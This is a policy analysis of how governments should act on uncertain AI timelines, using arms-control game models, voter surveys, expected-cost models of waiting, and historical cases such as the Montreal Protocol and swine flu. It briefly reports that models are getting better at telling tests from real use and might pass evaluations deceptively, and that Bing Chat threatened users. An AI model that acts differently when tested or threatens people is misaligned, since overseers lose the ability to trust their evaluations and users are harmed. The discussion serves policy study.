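which is zero or less when q is at least (L − H)/(L + H). With L at 10 and H at 2, a two-thirds chance of detection is enough. If H is 5, one-third is enough. Verification therefore doesn't have to be perfect, and countries that are more afraid of an accident can make do with weaker checks.

The calculation assumes that a country can still catch up after it detects cheating, which fast progress could make impossible. It also treats the two countries as identical, though they may value a lead or fear an accident very differently. But it does show that the rivalry argument is most open to challenge on verification, because someone who accepts all of the argument's claims about China can still favour an agreement if they think verification could work.

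### What voters want from AI policy

Surveys suggest that voters want AI rules, so a lack of public support probably doesn't explain why officials hold back. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. They asked, "Generally speaking, to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?" The average answer was well on the "agree" side in all seven countries, and support was highest in China, Britain and the United States.

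The question is easy to agree with because it doesn't mention any drawback. Lundgren and Tallberg therefore also had people choose between pairs of invented proposals, some aimed at safety and others at innovation. Respondents chose the safety proposals more often, by 12 percentage points (roughly 56% to 44%). This preference was clear but not overwhelming, and it was weaker among people with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs. Many officials belong to that group, so they may underestimate the demand for safety if they judge it by the people around them.

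American voters had already shown signs of wanting slower AI progress. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that asked 400 registered voters and 120 AI experts whether to pause, slow, maintain or accelerate development in response to risks from advanced AI. Voters were more likely than experts to want it slowed or paused, and more than half of both groups wanted international bodies or treaties to manage the risks.

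Lundgren and Tallberg found less enthusiasm for international rules in the countries that matter most for an agreement. Americans showed no clear preference between national and international regulation, and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. American voters might like a treaty with China for making AI safer, but a president who signed one couldn't count on much extra credit for choosing international rules.

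Neither survey shows whether AI would change anyone's vote. A person can strongly agree that AI needs regulation and still choose a candidate because of prices or health care. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman quoted by LaCasse, said in September 2026 that AI was consistently among the top issues for the voters he spoke to, if not the top one. This may mean that AI became more important to voters during 2026, but Foster was leading the campaign for a House committee on AI, and the people who talk to their congressman about AI aren't a random sample of voters.

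The public may also expect advanced AI much later than the officials who take fast forecasts seriously. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey of 1,026 Swedes conducted between June and October 2024. Only 28.4% thought AI would ever lead to computers or robots that could do every type of job as well as humans, and those who did mostly expected it to take more than 20 years. Oddly, more people, 33.9%, expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. Perhaps some respondents thought a superintelligent machine would still be unable to do some jobs, or perhaps they hadn't thought about either question for long. If voters elsewhere have similar expectations, an official who says AGI is near will be asking them to make sacrifices now for something most of them don't think will happen.

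Local votes on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, are a poor guide to what voters think about AI policy. A measure that blocks a data centre shows that residents will turn out and vote against something the AI industry wants, which an opinion poll can't show. But those residents may be worried about electricity bills, water, noise or the view. Someone who votes against a data centre in their own town might be happy for it to be built in another state, and might have no opinion about safety tests for frontier models. A vote in favour is just as hard to interpret, since the town may just want the tax revenue.

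### Disbelief or incentives?

Disbelief is the better explanation when an official won't take even easy steps that are unlikely to offend anyone. The anonymous lawmaker who dismissed Jacob Coxon's warning could have asked their own staff to study AI in depth, and voters and donors would hardly have noticed. Doubts about the warning, and the hope that a new committee would do the work, are enough to explain why the lawmaker didn't.

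Incentives explain inaction better than underestimation does when officials support measures that cost companies little and avoid those that cost them a lot. A government that pays for tests of frontier models must think the models could do something important. If it declines to give anyone the power to block a dangerous model, it may be worried about lobbying, lost investment or foreign competition. It could also believe that dangerous models are still many years away, so this pattern supports the incentives explanation but doesn't prove it.

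Officials may also want to protect their own influence. LaCasse reports that it could be hard to win support for the proposed House committee on AI from Democrats on committees that already oversee AI. They would have to share their influence with the new committee however quickly they expected AI to improve, so a better forecast would give them little reason to change their minds.

President Trump's talk of a race fits the rivalry argument, and his talk of a hoax suggests that he does not believe in the danger. In terms of the game above, he appears to think L is large and H is small. Persuading him that AI will progress even faster could strengthen his opposition to restraint.

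The rush of proposals in Congress in September 2026 is harder to classify. Some legislators apparently learned new things from Coxon's warning, which suggests that ignorance had been holding them back. But the warning also put AI in the news two months before an election, when legislators could expect some credit for responding. If their beliefs had changed, they should keep pressing for rules after the election, even when AI is no longer in the news.

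## How much does a wrong timeline change what a government should do now?

Suppose a danger will arrive once the time horizons of frontier models have doubled five more times. The danger is 35 months away if they double every seven months, and 20 months away if they double every four. A law that takes 24 months to pass and bring into force would be 11 months early at the slower pace and four months late at the faster one.

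A mistake about the doubling time doesn't always matter this much. If the danger is n doublings away and each takes d months, a law that takes L months is in time when nd is at least L. If the law takes 24 months, the danger must be at least 3.4 doublings away at the seven-month pace, or six at the four-month pace. The doubling time therefore decides the outcome only for dangers between 3.4 and six doublings away, because at either pace the law would be too late for closer dangers and in time for more distant ones. If horizons are now 16 hours, the dangers in that range appear when models can do tasks that take a skilled person between one and six months of full-time work.

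Starting late can do as much damage as a wrong forecast. If a law takes two years to make, a government that correctly expects the danger in 35 months but first spends a year on consultation will be a month late.

This arithmetic uses task length as a measure of danger, which is disputed. In *The Closing Window*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, Barnett (2026) says that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that their results are hard to translate into a level of risk. A model that can do months of programming work may also be little help to someone making a biological weapon, who still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. So nobody can say with confidence how many doublings away a danger is, and an error of one doubling moves the estimated date by four to seven months.

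### Acting now or waiting for evidence

A government also has to decide without knowing whether the danger is real. Suppose that acting now costs C and prevents the harm. If the government waits, there is a probability p that the danger is real. In that case clear evidence comes in time with probability q, and the government acts then at cost C. Otherwise it suffers the harm, H. The expected cost of waiting is

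p[qC + (1 − q)H].

In an example with invented numbers, C is 1, H is 20 and p is 0.1. If q is 0.9, the average loss from waiting is 0.29, much less than the loss of 1 from acting now. If q is 0.3, the average loss from waiting is 1.43, so acting now is better. The two choices are equal when q is about 0.53, and acting now is better when q is lower.

Faster progress can change the right choice by lowering q, even if the danger is no more likely or harmful. Suppose clear evidence appears when models are two doublings short of the dangerous level. The government then has 14 months' notice at the seven-month pace and eight months' at the four-month pace. If an emergency rule is equally likely to take any length of time from six to 18 months, the chance of finishing it in time is two-thirds with 14 months' notice and one-sixth with eight. The table applies these chances to measures with different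 costs, assuming that each would prevent all the harm.

| Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting, seven-month doubling | Cost of waiting, four-month doubling | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 1.67 | Act at either pace |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.68 | Wait at the slower pace, act at the faster |
| 3 | 0.87 | 1.72 | Wait at either pace |

A wrong timeline leads to the wrong decision only for the measure that costs 1, because the cheap measure is worth taking at either pace and the expensive one isn't worth taking at all. A better timeline also wouldn't persuade someone who puts p, the probability of the danger, below 5%. At that level, the measure that costs 1 isn't worth taking early even if evidence never comes in time.

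Climate economists have studied the same trade-off. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and the risk of fast tipping favour early action. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that when a failure can spread from one critical system to others, the harm from delay often multiplies, whereas the burdens of early safeguards often just add up.

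The waiting model leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- Rules often give only partial protection. If a rule prevents half the harm, the other half happens whether the government acts early or late, so H in the formula falls from 20 to 10. A rule that costs 1 is then never worth adopting early. A rule meant to buy time for safety research also depends on what the researchers achieve, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economic model of pacing AI, treats as uncertain.
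- Bad rules can persist. Suppose a rule written without good evidence has an even chance of being badly designed, and a bad one costs an extra 2 before anyone repeals it. Acting now then costs 2 on average, and waiting never costs more than that.
- Governments can learn from early rules. Suppose a reporting requirement costs 0.1 and raises q from 0.3 to 0.6. Waiting then costs 0.86, or 0.96 including the requirement. That is slightly better than acting fully now and much better than waiting without the requirement, which costs 1.43.

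### Two dilemmas about timing

Bengio and colleagues call this choice between acting too early and waiting too long the evidence dilemma, and they give reasons to think that q may be low for AI. AI already helps people commit fraud and blackmail, but systematic data on how often this happens are limited. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release.

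In 2025 several AI companies faced this dilemma too, and added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) defends the same approach for governments, using the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "anti-catastrophe principle". Under this principle, a catastrophic worst case can justify regulation without conclusive evidence, though governments should choose the cheapest ways to reduce the risk. The principle doesn't specify how much evidence a government needs before it acts.

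In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can change a technology easily when it is new, but can't yet foresee why they would need to. By the time the need is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission that, in the early days of the motor car, thought the worst problem was the dust cars threw up from the roads. Collingridge therefore favoured decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong.

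In the evidence dilemma, the risk of waiting is that harm may come before proof, while in Collingridge's, proof may come in time but acting on it may by then cost too much. The waiting model leaves out this second risk because it assumes that acting later costs the same as acting now. If delay raises the cost of acting from 1 to 5, the value of q below which acting now is better rises from 0.53 to about 0.67.

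How quickly AI becomes hard to change depends on both how fast models improve and how fast people adopt them. If companies and public services adopt AI slowly, governments will have more time to correct its effects on work and public services than the pace of model improvement alone would suggest. Slow adoption won't give them more time to prepare for cyberattacks, because attackers don't have to wait for anyone else to adopt the technology.

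### How much evidence should a rule need?

When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on frontier AI in 2024, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies.

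Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence before regulating can make evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers that an opponent could use in court, so some evidence may never exist unless the law requires it. A good record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after nine successful flights.

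Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that poor evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because those rules produce the evidence. The reporting requirement in the waiting model is an example of a process rule.

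They list 15 measures of this kind, including registering frontier models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess risks. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 as of February 2025 and Britain only one, a government institute for studying AI.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues asked for strong evidence only before policies that commit a government heavily, and they also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring. Casper and colleagues complain that this proposal gives regulators no clear role in these measures and that its research milestones are too vague to tell when researchers have met them. The criticism is fair, since a government could cite unfinished research indefinitely as a reason to wait. Casper and Bommasani nonetheless both helped write the second *International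 AI Safety Report*.

Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the article's 17 authors had unlisted ties to AI companies. A note was later added to the article that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. The ties don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to check it more carefully, as readers would check a company's forecast.

The main disagreement is about how much of a burden process rules impose. Casper and colleagues call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible". That is plausible for a registration form but less so for a full outside assessment, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. Sarma and colleagues warn that such burdens are easy to underweight because nobody can count the research that people never began. Critics also fear that disclosure will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues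 reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence. A harder problem is that a company may write its risk assessment with a court in mind if it expects one to read it.

### The case for resilience

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should put less effort into pre-empting dangers from AI and more into resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They argue for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and defend it in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), both from the Knight Institute.

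They would first reject p in the waiting model. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. There is no record of similar events or precise model for AI catastrophes, so people's estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. With C at 1 and H at 20, someone who puts p at 1% should always wait, while someone who puts it at 50% should act unless q is above 0.95, so the formula can't settle their disagreement.

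Narayanan and Kapoor also think the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject, such as disputed forecasts. A ban on releasing a model restricts companies that have harmed nobody, as well as everyone who would have used the model for good purposes.

Such bans might not work for long either. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. Holding back a dangerous model therefore gains a government only a few months. To gain more time, it would have to restrict open-weight models, then perhaps published research and the movement of researchers. If someone then leaked a model or found a much cheaper way to train one, a country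 that had relied on restrictions would have few other defences.

Resilience relies on many separate defences. For years, attackers have been able to freely download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders could use the same tools and had better access to the systems they were testing, so the tools became an important part of cyber defence. Governments can defend against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures also work against attackers who don't use AI, so they are worth having even if AI progress stalls.

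The United States has also restricted a digital technology before and reversed course. It imposed export controls on encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive branch decisions loosened the restrictions, and encryption then became the basis of online banking and shopping.

This is a strong case against making a ban the main defence against misuse. But resilience measures can also come too late. If hospitals need three years to secure their computers and the danger is 20 months away, they won't be ready in time, and delaying a model's release by a few months could help a lot. At a four-month doubling time, a four-month delay equals one doubling. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this argument. They say well-run government tests before release could give defenders more time, and they expect the transition to be rough for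 schools, hospitals and power grids.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case is weaker on loss of control. They argue that an AI system would have to prove itself in less important work before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions, and that a system that misunderstood its instructions would fail at that stage. But a system that can tell when it is being tested might pass anyway, and models have been getting better at telling. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and expect advances in AI to improve detection too. If detection falls behind, safety will depend more on defences outside the model.

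They also acknowledge that, if they are wrong about superintelligence, some resilience measures would be dangerous. Openly releasing powerful models helps defenders and prevents a few companies from controlling the technology, but it could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course. That is good advice for a subsidy, which a government can withdraw, but not for an open release, because a government can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

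### How delay can remove the option to act

In a paper published in August 2026, Barnett examines what could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they all agreed that they should. He considers an international agreement that would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power. Inspectors would check compliance by monitoring the large data centres that hold most advanced chips.

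Barnett identifies 15 developments that would make this harder, and rates five as almost impossible to reverse and six as difficult to reverse. Smugglers and ordinary buyers may spread chips too widely for anyone to find them. Developers may learn to train a large model across many small sites. If someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, deleting it won't solve the problem, because nobody knows how to prove to another country that no copies remain. Training such a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so inspectors would have far more places to watch.

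Better algorithms could make the agreement ineffective even if everyone complies with it. They reduce the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, depending on the estimate. Suppose a dangerous model now needs 10,000 times as much computing power as an unmonitored site can supply. Someone could train it at such a site about eight years from now if the factor is 3, or just over two years from now if it is 60. The date by which governments must act is therefore at least as uncertain as the date of the danger.

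Governments also can't count on seeing the deadline coming. Barnett argues that there are no clear points of no return, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training a model what it will be able to do. He therefore recommends some relatively cheap steps now: tracking chips, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, developing ways to monitor how data centres use their chips, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and talking to China.

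Barnett's paper is an argument, and its ratings of what can be reversed are his own judgements rather than measurements. His institute also favours an international halt to the development of more advanced AI. The steps he proposes wouldn't stop algorithms from improving, so governments could still choose restraint for longer, but not indefinitely. Some steps may also have bigger drawbacks than he suggests. For example, he wants small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning advanced chips, which would increase the concentration of power that Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

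Barnett agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that control over who has powerful AI weakens as training gets cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't depend on such control, but Barnett concludes that they should secure it while they can. Relying on resilience, as Narayanan and Kapoor propose, is the better plan if defenders can cope with whatever models become widely available. But if some models would overwhelm any defence, a government that waited to find out might no longer be able to restrict them.

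The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) also argues for keeping the government's options open. Its argument requires only a "real possibility" of transformative AI within ten years, along with deep uncertainty about what it will do and a belief that some government oversight will be necessary.

### Which measures depend on a fast timeline?

Different policies can sensibly assume different timelines. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to plan security policy on the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability does much more harm than building testing capacity too early. They advise basing labour policy on observed effects, such as job losses and wage changes.

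The waiting model helps explain the difference. Unemployment usually shows up in statistics while there is still time to help, so q is fairly high. There might be no usable warning before an AI model helps someone release a pathogen. But Sarma and colleagues add that governments need to set up better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes years in advance, even if they spend little on them until jobs disappear. If AI automated many kinds of office work at once, retraining might not help much, because there might be too few new jobs to train people for.

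Sarma and colleagues also give the case against always planning for the shortest timeline. Money spent on a speculative danger can't go to a present one, and badly designed rules can protect large companies from competitors. If the possibility of catastrophe were enough to justify a precaution, it could justify almost any amount of spending. They therefore give priority to measures that work across many scenarios. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, similarly proposes that a government's arrangements should remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues at its present rate or accelerates. He doesn't test his framework, but this standard is useful for sorting measures.

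| Measure | If progress is slow | If progress is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff and testing capacity in government | Helps officials buy and oversee AI | Helps them recognise a dangerous model in time |
| Incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Provides evidence for better rules later | May provide the only early warning |
| DNA screening and better cyber defence | Protects against attackers who don't use AI | Becomes more urgent |
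| Systems for retraining and unemployment support | Help with job losses from any cause | Would take too long to build after layoffs begin |
| Tracking advanced chips | May prove unnecessary, at a modest cost | Keeps restraint possible |
| Licences and powers to block a model's release | May entrench bad rules and large companies | May be the only protection ready in time |
| A limit on training more capable models | Gives up benefits to avoid a distant danger | May prevent severe harm, if countries can verify it |

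The measures from government testing to retraining systems are worth taking on any timeline. The case for licences and training limits depends much more on a fast timeline, or on a belief that the danger is both likely and severe. Chip tracking makes sense as a kind of insurance for a government that doubts it will ever want to restrain AI but isn't sure.

Casper and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor, and Barnett disagree about much, but all support incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Yet in May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had yet to see concrete action from the US federal government even on measures with support from both sides, such as transparency and auditing. An official who expected slow progress would still have had good reason to support these measures, so a wrong timeline does not explain their absence well. It could more easily explain why a government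 has no licences or training limits, because an official who thinks dangerous models are decades away can reasonably decide to wait.

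## When have governments acted on warnings about other risks?

Governments have sometimes restricted an industry before scientists had confirmed the danger. In 1987 they agreed to limit chemicals suspected of damaging the ozone layer, while researchers still disagreed about what was causing the ozone hole. Governments have also sometimes failed to prepare for dangers they considered serious. Before 2020 Britain officially rated a pandemic as one of its gravest risks, but it was still unprepared for COVID-19.

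### Disasters that change policy and disasters that don't

The political scientist Thomas Birkland defined Kingdon's loose idea of a focusing event precisely enough to study it. The event must be sudden, harmful and fairly rare, and it must affect a particular place or community. He calls it a "potential" focusing event because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention it will attract.

Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most such events change which issues dominate discussion in their field. What happens next depends partly on who is organised, because some groups use a disaster to widen the debate and others try to contain it. After an oil spill, environmental campaigners can blame a company, but after an earthquake there may be nobody to blame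 and few people campaigning for stricter building codes.

The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings get at least as much attention but seldom change the law. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that on such divisive subjects, each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. It also cites research suggesting that a single event rarely creates an opportunity for change, and that opportunities more often come as experience of similar events builds up.

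DeLeo and colleagues then looked at how disease outbreaks from 1995 to 2020 affected the number of entries about emerging diseases in the Congressional Record, which reports what members say in Congress. They interpret their model as showing that 1.7 million more COVID-19 cases in a quarter were associated with almost 70% more entries, though the usual interpretation would be a doubling. Eight more human cases of avian flu were associated with about 32% more. Congress's attention was evidently not proportional to the number of people who were ill.

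Between March and August 2020, Congress passed 11 laws in response to COVID-19, including one worth $2 trillion. They paid for tests, sick leave and help for businesses, but DeLeo and colleagues found none designed to prevent a similar crisis. It was still early in the pandemic, but American disaster spending shows the same preference for relief over preparedness.

### How officials hear warnings

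After a disaster, people often find that someone had predicted it and conclude that officials ignored a clear warning. *Warning about War* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) tests this conclusion by studying how the United States, Britain, Germany and three international organisations received warnings about conflicts in Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine.

*(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019), a book chapter on Rwanda, finds that most of the documents cited as warnings of the genocide contained no warning. They reported worrying signs, which are easy to assemble into a forecast once the outcome is known. Rwanda is the best-known example of a genocide that governments are said to have failed to stop for lack of political will, but the chapter concludes that a lack of persuasive warnings was as much of a problem. That doesn't excuse what governments did once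 the killing had begun.

The book's last chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (2019), picks out six factors that matter most:

- how hard the particular conflict was to diagnose
- how much the government had at stake in the country
- the ability and credibility of officials who gave warnings
- whether a few respected outsiders were also pressing the case
- how many other problems were competing for attention
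- what policy the government already favoured

Warners can't control some of these, but they can at least be clear. In an essay in *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention* (Zapata, Abdulshafi and colleagues, 2022), De Franco says persuasive warnings name a specific danger and explain why it matters to the recipient. She adds that a warning can come too early to be useful to an official already dealing with several crises.

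Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, advises warners to recommend something that officials can do today. He thinks this helps explain the influence of Imperial College London's model of COVID-19, which estimated deaths under different policies. But a warner who proposes something officials consider politically impossible may lose credibility. British officials at first thought a lockdown like China's was inconceivable, so they didn't examine it in depth.

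These findings come from close study of a few conflicts, so they are better evidence of how warnings can succeed or fail than of how often they do. Meyer also accepts that warnings may sometimes fail mainly because leaders won't listen.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would break down high in the atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, so losing it would cause more skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but companies kept finding other uses for the gases.

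In May 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Nobody had predicted so large a loss. Some researchers blamed chlorine, others air currents or the solar cycle. On 16 September 1987, while research aircraft were still taking measurements over Antarctica, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It required industrial countries to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. About two weeks later, scientists announced the first results of the flights, which pointed strongly to chlorine from CFCs as the cause.

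Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* that the delegates left the ozone hole out of their discussions because its cause was unknown. They relied instead on models of how CFCs would affect ozone worldwide. But the hole had made the ozone layer front-page news, so it may still have helped create support for a treaty.

The US Environmental Protection Agency expected the treaty to cost the country only around $20 billion over many decades and to bring benefits more than a hundred times larger, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. A company with good substitutes could profit from the limits on CFCs.

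The Montreal Protocol provided for regular scientific reviews, and governments tightened it in 1990 and 1992 as the evidence grew. Industrial countries ended almost all production of CFCs by 1996, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

### The year 2000 repairs

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Programmers had pointed this out since the 1970s, but a September 1993 article in *Computerworld* by the consultant Peter de Jager made the problem widely known. Anyone could confirm the fault by setting a computer's clock forward, but it was much harder to tell how many important systems would fail or whether one failure would cause others.

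The British government set up Action 2000 in 1997 to help businesses prepare for the year 2000 computer bug. President Bill Clinton created a council to coordinate American repairs in February 1998, and that October he signed a law that encouraged companies to share what they knew by limiting how opponents could use their statements in court. Finding the faulty dates, correcting them and testing the result was tedious but well understood. The repairs cost the US federal government about $8.5 billion, and the Commerce Department estimated the cost to the whole country at about $100 billion.

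Little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The United States lost some of its spy-satellite data for a few days, and a computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. But countries that had done much less to prepare, such as Italy and Russia, also had few serious failures.

This suggests that some of the money was wasted, though it doesn't show how much, because those countries relied less on computers and could use software that suppliers had already corrected for customers elsewhere. Nobody can compare the United States with an equally computerised country that made no repairs.

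Governments had an unusually easy task here because most organisations would suffer from their own failures, so they had good reason to pay for repairs without being forced. No one could postpone the deadline, either.

### The 1976 swine flu vaccination

In February 1976 a young soldier died of flu at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Tests identified a virus like the one thought to have caused the 1918 pandemic, and investigators later found that it had infected more than 200 soldiers. In March David Sencer, who ran the federal Center for Disease Control, wrote of a "strong possibility" that the virus would spread widely the next winter. He recommended vaccinating the whole country. Drug companies knew how to make the vaccine, and Sencer wanted them to start at once so it would be ready in time.

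President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March and asked Congress for $135 million. When vaccination began in October, nobody had found the virus spreading outside Fort Dix. The government had vaccinated more than 40 million people when it stopped the programme in December, after some of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or several hundred in all, and a few dozen people died.

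The original decision to vaccinate was more reasonable than it now looks. Suppose there was a 2% chance of a pandemic that would kill 70,000 Americans, roughly the estimated toll of the 1957 pandemic, and that vaccination would save half of them. The programme would save 700 lives on average, far more than the vaccine killed.

But officials could have made the vaccine and stored it until there was another outbreak. If that would have saved three-quarters as many lives, vaccinating immediately would have saved only 175 more lives on average. By October, after a winter in the southern hemisphere with no outbreaks, the chance of a pandemic was much lower. If it had fallen to 0.2%, vaccinating immediately would have saved about 18 more lives, probably fewer than the vaccine killed.

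In their 1978 study for the US government, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised officials for treating the production and use of the vaccine as a single decision. Officials also hadn't decided beforehand what evidence would make them stop. The government acted on a reasonable warning but had no plan for learning that the danger was receding.

### Pandemic planning before COVID-19

Britain had plenty of warning that a pandemic would come. Its 2017 National Risk Register, the government's public list of possible emergencies, estimated that pandemic flu could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, but that other new infectious diseases could kill up to 100. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was for flu.

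Officials had also tested their plans. In February 2016 an exercise about MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing. In October a larger exercise, Cygnus, showed that Britain couldn't cope with a severe flu pandemic. By June 2020 the government had finished acting on only eight of the 22 lessons from Cygnus. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away from the work.

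The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, *Module 1 report* (2024), that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. According to The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*, the inquiry also found that better preparation might have reduced both the deaths and the economic damage.

Preparing for flu was sensible, but the plans assumed that the disease would spread whatever the government did, so officials thought more about coping with its effects than about slowing it down. Meyer adds that many people remembered Britain being criticized for overreacting to a mild swine flu pandemic in 2009, while leaders in many Asian countries had more dangerous viruses in mind. South Korea, for example, had changed its law after a MERS outbreak in 2015 so that regulators could approve tests quickly in an emergency. It approved its first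 COVID-19 test in early February 2020.

Keeping a stock of tests and a team of contact tracers costs money every year, even when there is no outbreak. VaccineNation's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry demands fundamental change* quotes the inquiry's view that the cost of such protection is "vastly outweighed" by the cost of going without it. The inquiry accepted that politicians may be tempted to deal with more immediate problems. Its recommendations include a national exercise at least every three years and an independent statutory body responsible for preparedness (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024). These would make it harder for a government to forget about pandemics between outbreaks, though a future government could still ignore an exercise's findings.

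### Conditions that recur

How certain the danger was made surprisingly little difference to whether governments acted. They acted on ozone when the theory was still incomplete and on swine flu after a single outbreak, but Britain neglected parts of its pandemic planning even though experts were confident that another pandemic would come. This is another reason to doubt that better forecasts of AI progress would be enough to produce binding rules.

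The kind of remedy needed seems to have mattered more. CFC limits, software repairs and a vaccine were all specific measures that a government could order or pay for, and people already knew roughly how to provide them. Preparing for an unknown disease is a much vaguer task with no obvious end. Each year's spending must compete with more urgent claims, and voters rarely reward preparedness.

It also helped when those who had to pay could benefit from the action. DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs, and companies that repaired their computers protected their own business. Without such rewards, a government may have to overcome organised opposition when the danger has not yet harmed anyone.

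A familiar precedent can make a warning more persuasive without making it more accurate. Memories of 1918 helped win support for the swine flu vaccine. Experience with MERS prepared South Korea for a coronavirus, but Britain's long preparation for flu led its planners to focus on the wrong disease. Precedents are most useful when officials have checked how they differ from the new risk as well as how they resemble it.

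Four famous cases can't establish how important each condition is. People remember the Montreal Protocol because it worked and COVID-19 because so many died. They are much less likely to remember a false alarm that officials dismissed, or a quiet repair that prevented an accident.

Studying only disasters can mislead. Suppose officials receive 200 warnings, ten of which turn out to be right, and ignore 160, including eight of those ten. A historian of the disasters would see eight mistakes. But officials also ignored 152 of the 190 false warnings, which is the same 80%. Their failure was that they couldn't tell good warnings from bad ones. Acting on all 200 would have meant 190 unnecessary responses.

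### How to tell whether a warning changed policy

People can easily credit a warning for a decision that officials would have made anyway, so a claim that a warning changed policy should pass four tests.

A government has acted on a warning only if the warning came before the decision. Checking this requires finding out when officials started work on the policy, because a government may respond to a warning by announcing a policy it had already been drafting for months.

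A government that acts after a warning may also have other reasons for acting. In the summer of 1976, Congress was reluctant to make the government liable for harm from the swine flu vaccine, though insurers refused to cover the manufacturers. Then an unidentified illness, later named Legionnaires' disease, killed people who had attended a convention in Philadelphia. Congress passed the liability law within days, even though tests had already ruled out swine flu. Sencer's warning led to the vaccination programme, but the law probably passed when it did because of the scare in Philadelphia.

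Evidence that a government acted on a warning should include documents or statements from officials that credit the warning. Papers written at the time are better evidence than memoirs, since a minister may later want to seem far-sighted. But even at the time, officials sometimes cite an expert's warning to justify what they already wanted to do, so the best evidence is a record showing that they favoured one course, received the warning and then chose another.

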